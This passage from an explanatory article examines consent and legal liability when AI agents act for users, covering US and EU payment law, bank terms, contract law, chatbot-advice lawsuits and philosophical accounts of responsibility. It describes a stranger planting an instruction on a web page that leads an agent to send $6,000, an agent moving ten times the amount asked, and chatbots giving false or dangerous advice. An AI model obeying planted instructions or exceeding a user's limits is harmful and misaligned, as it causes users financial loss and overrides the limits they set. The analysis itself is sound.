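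A standing rule of "never" is a clear refusal. "Allow" is valid consent when the rule is narrow, such as groceries from one shop up to $80 a week, but a general permission to spend money shows almost nothing about what the user wants. "Ask" isn't consent to any action. Of the 35 people who wrote rules in Yan's experiment, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories, so whether they consented to an action still depended on what they did when the prompt appeared.

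When a model reviews the actions and the user sees few or none of them, she consents to the arrangement rather than to each step. That consent can be enough for routine work if she chose the arrangement, knows roughly what will happen without her, and can switch it off. Her consent is less convincing when the company chooses for her. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several paid plans. Users can change the setting, but those who never notice it have agreed to very little. The evidence from the 1,053 testers suggests they may still be safer than if they approved every command themselves. But being safer on average doesn't replace the user's own decision about a large payment or a message that reveals someone else's secret.

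## Who is responsible when the decision turns out badly?

In the United States, a customer who gives an AI agent the password to her bank account may have to bear the loss if it makes a bad payment. Federal law protects her well against thieves but poorly against people she has given access to the account. It is unclear which rule applies when a stranger deceives her agent. People harmed by a chatbot's advice can sue the company that runs it, but proving that the advice caused the harm is often hard. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame when software does something that nobody intended or could have predicted.

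### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit card payments and most electronic transfers from Americans' personal bank accounts. It generally doesn't cover business accounts or wire transfers.

Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if the customer gave that person an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of making transfers, including an online banking password, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

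Regulation E's official commentary applies this exception even to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a man lends his nephew a debit card to withdraw $50 and the nephew takes $500, the man has no claim against the bank under the regulation. But if a thief gets the card from the man by robbery or fraud, the thief's withdrawals are unauthorised.

The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly she reports it.

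| When the customer reports | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or password was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | Also any transfers after the 60 days that a prompt report would have prevented |

The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, and it can't raise the limit on a customer's liability because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. After she reports a problem, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it returns the money provisionally.

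A bank cannot avoid these rules by contract either. The Act forbids any agreement that waives a customer's rights under it, except to settle an existing dispute.

### Three ways to lose $6,000

Suppose the woman with the savings account gives her agent her banking password.

In one version of the story, she tells the agent to move $6,000 to an account that she believes will keep paying 4%, and it does. The rate drops after three months. She can't get anything back under Regulation E because she wanted the transfer and the bank carried it out, even though the agent told her about the rate. The result would usually be the same if the new "bank" were a scam. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams since October 2024, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

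In another version, she asks the agent to move $600 to try out the new bank, and it moves $6,000 into a one-year deposit with a penalty for early withdrawal. If the agent counts as someone she gave access to, it is in the same position as the nephew, and she bears the loss even though it exceeded her instruction. The bank could also argue that she benefited, because the money is in an account in her own name.

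The customer might reply that the exception covers only a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. But this argument could defeat her own claim, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a *person* other than the customer initiated it. If the agent is just a tool, the natural conclusion is that she made the transfer herself. The appeals court reasoned similarly about hacking law in Amazon's case against Perplexity. That reasoning helped Perplexity, but it could cost a bank customer her refund. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, the bank can also argue that the developer is an organisation and that she gave it her password.

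In the last version, the agent reads a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction, and it sends $6,000 to the stranger's account. She has a much better case here. The stranger is a person, had no authority to make the transfer, and didn't get her password from her. She got no benefit from the transfer, and carelessness in choosing an agent shouldn't count against her any more than writing her PIN on her card would. If a court agreed, she would get back $5,950 for a theft reported in time, or at least $5,500 for one reported a little late.

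The bank would answer that the stranger never had her password either. The agent made the transfer, using access she had given it. The bank could make the same argument if a scammer had talked her nephew into sending the money, and it would probably be a strong one. It is unsettled whether to treat the agent as a gullible nephew or as a lock that the stranger picked, and the wording of the law leaves room for either view. Treating it as a lock seems more faithful to the law's purpose, since the stranger set out to take her money and used the agent to do it.

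Access tokens add to the uncertainty, because it is debatable whether a token that only software can use is an access device the customer has "furnished". Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Credit cards and European payments

An American can lose at most $50 to unauthorised use of a credit card, however late she reports it. But the definition of authority is broader for credit cards than for bank transfers. It includes apparent authority, which someone has when the cardholder's words or actions make them seem authorised. Saving a card in an agent's wallet could easily create apparent authority.

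Under certain conditions, credit card customers can also withhold payment from the card company over a dispute with the seller, such as when goods never arrive. Debit card customers mostly lack this right. PYMNTS reports that the two kinds of card therefore give people different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. The right to withhold payment is useful when the seller has done something wrong, but it won't help the man whose agent booked an overnight flight against his wishes, because the airline provided the flight it sold.

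In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it. A bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record showing that someone used the right password doesn't necessarily prove consent. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent in protecting her login details. A bank might well argue that a customer who gave those details to an AI agent was grossly negligent.

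European banks also have to ask for a second check on most online payments, such as a code linked to the exact amount and payee. If the woman sees "€6,000" on her phone and confirms it, she will struggle to argue later that she agreed to only €600. If the agent can read the code and enter it for her, the check is very little evidence of what she agreed to.

| What happened | US bank transfer | US credit card | EU payment |
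|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a bad instruction | The customer bears the loss | The customer pays, unless the seller is at fault | The customer usually bears the loss |
| The agent exceeds a good instruction | Probably the customer | Probably the customer | Depends on what she approved |
| A stranger deceives the agent | Unsettled; $50 or $500 at most if unauthorised and reported within 60 days of the statement | Unsettled; $50 at most if unauthorised | Unsettled; €50 at most unless she was grossly negligent |

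### The banks rewrite their terms

American banks restricted agents' access in October, then began telling customers that they would be responsible for agents that got in anyway. In November, Citi changed its online agreement to caution customers against using outside agents and to make customers responsible for what those agents do on their behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America gave similar warnings.

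Under Wells Fargo terms that took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The customer is also responsible for managing the tool's access. According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers accepted the change by continuing to use online banking. That is weak consent, since many of them probably never read the notice.

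Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer authorised all transactions her representatives made in the account, "including those you did not want or intend". She was solely responsible for these transactions unless the law prohibited that, and she was also responsible for supervising her representatives. But that version defined a representative as a person with authority, which left the status of an AI tool unclear.

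Truist, another large American bank, has gone further. Its new terms start on 14 January 2027 and allow agents to connect only by methods the bank has approved in writing. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* explains that the bank hasn't approved any agent or outside AI platform. If a customer breaks the terms by using one, Truist may still treat the agent's instructions as hers, "subject to applicable law", until she changes her login details or tells the bank that the agent is no longer authorised.

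Neither Wells Fargo's nor Truist's summary distinguishes between an agent that follows its user's instructions and one that a stranger has hijacked. Because federal law bars waivers, these terms can't make an unauthorised transfer authorised. If Regulation E protects the woman when a stranger deceives her agent, her bank has to refund her regardless of the terms she accepted online. If the exception applies because she gave the agent access, she had no right to a refund even without those terms.

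So for personal accounts, the new terms may change less than they appear to. They still matter in several ways:

- They give the bank an argument in uncertain cases. It can point to the agreement as evidence that the customer knowingly gave the agent authority.
- They may discourage valid claims. A customer who reads that she is responsible for her agent may not ask for a refund that the law entitles her to.
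- They have more force where Regulation E doesn't apply. Truist adds the same terms to its agreement for businesses, which have much less protection.

A bank's terms can go beyond what the law allows. An older version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, without the new AI terms, treats any access with valid codes as "duly authorized", whoever uses them. If a thief steals a personal customer's password, Citi can't enforce that term against her, because the Act makes the bank prove authorisation and caps her loss.

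Courts may take time to resolve the uncertain cases. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration, a private process without a jury, and prevents customers from joining a class action. Arbitrators' decisions don't bind later cases, and few customers would spend years fighting alone over $6,000.

Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to sue. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were looking more closely at banks' liability terms for AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers.

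A bank could break consumer law by including a clause it can't enforce, because the clause may mislead customers about their rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, issued guidance warning companies about this in 2024 and withdrew it in 2025, but the ban on deceptive practices remained. Banks can correctly answer that a clause drafted with a phrase such as "subject to applicable law" preserves customers' rights, but customers who don't already know the law can't tell from the phrase what those rights are.

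### When an agent's contract binds its user

Because a payment usually settles a contract, the user may still owe the seller money even if her bank refunds her. All American states except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows software, called an "electronic agent", to form contracts even when no human reviews what it does. A purchase binds a person if it was legally that person's act, and a secure login is one way to show that it was.

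The official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law from 1999, states that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". It adds that AI might let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves it to the courts to adapt.

The law is more flexible about human agents. Suppose a man tells his assistant to spend no more than $500 at an auction, and the assistant buys a painting for $5,000. The man must pay if he gave the seller reason to believe that the assistant could spend that much. Otherwise, he can usually refuse, and the seller can claim against the assistant for pretending to have authority. When software overspends, the seller can't sue the software, so the courts are under more pressure to hold the user to the deal.

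Signed mandates could give users back some of this protection. An airline that receives a mandate with a $500 limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $700. But if the mandate leaves out the man's instruction not to book an overnight flight, the airline has no reason to doubt a $480 overnight booking, and he is probably bound by it.

The 1999 act lets people cancel some transactions made by mistake. If a shopper orders ten lamps instead of one from an automated shop that gave her no chance to correct the order, she can withdraw by promptly reporting the mistake and returning the lamps unused. This rule covers a person's error when using someone else's software, but it doesn't clearly cover an error by her own agent. Even if it did, an ordinary confirmation page would probably defeat her claim.

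Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge matters when software makes a trade. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore currency exchange led a trading program to sell the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times its market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's highest court considered whether they were invalid because one side had known of the other's mistake. Since the program couldn't know anything, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended, and upheld the trades. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. A language model's developer writes no rule for a particular purchase and may know nothing about it, and the user may have written only "find me a flight", so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts.

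### Claims against developers and sellers

Users who can't recover their money from a bank may turn to the agent's developer, but the developer's contract often limits what they can claim. OpenAI's American terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous year. Someone on a $20-a-month plan could therefore recover at most $240 of a $6,000 loss. Courts can refuse to enforce such caps, for instance in cases of serious misconduct.

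Suing for negligence is also difficult because American courts often don't allow claims for financial losses when nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. Europe's new product liability law, which expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, has a similar gap. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the developer was careless, but not for a financial loss alone, such as money lost in a bad transfer.

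Payment law might apply directly to some developers. Regulation E can cover a company that gives customers a way to access their bank accounts and agrees to make transfers for them, even if it isn't a bank. An AI company that moved money directly from users' bank accounts might have to investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers itself. A company that only passes a saved card to a shop's checkout is less likely to have these duties.

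According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement lawyer told bankers in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good argument for this simpler rule, because the provider can improve the software and spread the cost of its mistakes over all its users. If one transfer in 10,000 lost $6,000 by sending it to the wrong place, covering the losses would cost an average of 60 cents per transfer.

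The rule would also need good evidence of the user's instructions. Otherwise, a man who regretted buying a $495 flight could claim he had set a limit of $400, and a provider that kept no record of the request couldn't disprove it. The rule wouldn't cover bad advice, because an agent that tells a user something false and then follows the instruction he gives as a result hasn't exceeded his instructions.

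Sellers are responsible in more familiar ways. A shop that lies about a laptop's memory is liable whether a person or an agent reads the lie. A shop that plants instructions to make agents buy expensive laptops might be committing fraud. A payment from a seller to an agent's developer is harder to judge. If the developer hides the payment and its agent recommends the seller's product, the buyer may be able to claim that the developer deceived him, but he has to find out about the payment first.

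### When a chatbot gives harmful advice

An early case about a chatbot's advice involved a small sum and a clear error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after the trip. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on another page of the site, didn't allow applications after travel.

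In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

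The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually favourable to the customer. The chatbot was giving information about the airline's own fares, the correct answer was available, and the loss was easy to calculate. A general assistant that recommends another company's savings account has poorer access to the facts, and it usually carries a warning that it can make mistakes.

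Warnings that an AI assistant may be wrong can help a company in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the warnings and the journalist's own knowledge would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the statement as fact. But this was a libel case, and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A warning should count for less when a company advertises its assistant as a source of financial or medical help and expects people to rely on it.

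Causation is often the hardest thing for an individual to prove, because experiments measure averages and a court has to decide what happened to one person. If 20 of every 100 savers switch banks when left alone and 30 do after talking to an assistant, at most about a third of those 30 switched because of the assistant, assuming it put nobody off. Civil courts normally require a probability above one half, so this average wouldn't be enough on its own. In the e-book experiment, active persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from about 20% to 61%. On the same assumption, persuasion caused about two thirds of those choices, which would be enough. A transcript in which the user writes "then I'll do what you say" could strengthen the user's case considerably.

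States can avoid part of this problem, because they can generally sue a company for misleading the public without proving how each customer reacted. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press, which described the suits in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), also counted more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

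OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. This reply addresses the allegation that it neglected children's safety more directly than the claims about adults. A tribunal could analyse an alleged false statement about a medicine much as one analysed Air Canada's error. The alleged encouragement of someone's delusion over weeks of conversation may involve few checkable falsehoods, so a claim about it has to concern how the company designed, tested or advertised the product.

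In an earlier private case, OpenAI also pointed to the user's conduct. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The case raises the legal and moral question of whether a vulnerable teenager's breach of the terms should reduce the company's responsibility.

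### Is anyone to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. He held that people are responsible only if they know enough about the machine's behaviour and have enough control over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for defects and the operator for misuse, but neither can fully predict what a machine that learns will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

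The agent that moved $6,000 instead of $600 is the best candidate for such a gap. The woman gave a sensible instruction, and perhaps the developer had tested the agent carefully. But the developer can foresee that the agent will make some errors without foreseeing this one. A carmaker doesn't know whose brakes will fail, but it may know that one set in 10,000 will, and it decides whether that rate is low enough to sell the car. AI companies similarly measure how often their agents fail. Matthias's argument is more convincing for a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

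When a stranger plants an instruction that makes an assistant lose a user's money, the stranger is plainly to blame, but the user still bears the loss if nobody can find him. Compensation is a separate problem from blame, and a rule that makes a bank or developer reimburse the user can solve it even if neither did anything wrong.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human often takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the human's expense.

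One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Investigators blamed the operators' errors, though the design had misled them.

An approval prompt that shows a command but not its effect puts the user in a similar position. She seems to have been in control because she could press "deny", even if she had no practical way to see what was wrong. Bank terms that make customers responsible for managing their agents could have the same result. Most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests this would be common. But sometimes the user does deserve the blame. If she reads a clear warning that a payee looks fraudulent and pays anyway, she has real control over what happens.

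Other philosophers reply to Matthias that responsibility doesn't have to belong to one person who controlled everything. Sven Nyholm argued in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that self-driving cars and similar machines usually act in collaboration with people, who supervise them, set their goals and can change how they work. Those people can be responsible for what the machines do, as a manager is for what a team does. On this approach, each party's share of responsibility can depend on how much it controlled, what it knew or should have known, and what it stood to gain.

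| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Chooses the task, the access and the limits | Her own plans and debts | A better rate with less work |
| Developer | Trains the agent and designs its prompts | How often the agent fails | Subscriptions, and perhaps sellers' fees |
| Bank | Can delay or block an unusual transfer | The amount, the payee and past payments | Fees and deposits |

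Control and knowledge are familiar grounds for blame, but benefiting from an activity is better understood as a reason to pay for the harm it causes. Employers have long had to compensate people their employees injure at work, even when the employers did nothing wrong, partly because they profit from the work. By the same reasoning, a developer that earns money from millions of transfers could fairly cover the losses from the few that go wrong.

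By this reasoning, responsibility differs across the three transfers. If the agent invents the 4% rate, the developer is mostly responsible, though the woman could have checked the bank's page. If the agent moves ten times what she asked, the developer bears even more of the responsibility. If a stranger hijacks the agent, he deserves the blame, but the developer and perhaps the bank had the best chance of stopping him, since a bank can notice a $6,000 payment to a new payee.

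A serious objection to sharing responsibility is that each company can blame the others, leaving the user to pursue all of them to recover anything. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring one party to refund the customer at once and letting it recover the money from the others later. Britain has banks split the cost of scam payments equally, which shows that a rough division can work without agreement on exactly who was at fault.

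Users should bear some responsibility too. In the die-rolling experiments, people cheated more when they could set a vague goal and leave the false reporting to a machine. If only developers were responsible for what agents did, users could safely get a false tax return by asking an agent to "maximise my refund". A developer can also shift some responsibility back to the user by giving her real control. If the woman reads "Send $6,000, ten times what you asked for, and lock it away for a year?" and presses "allow", she has much less reason to complain.
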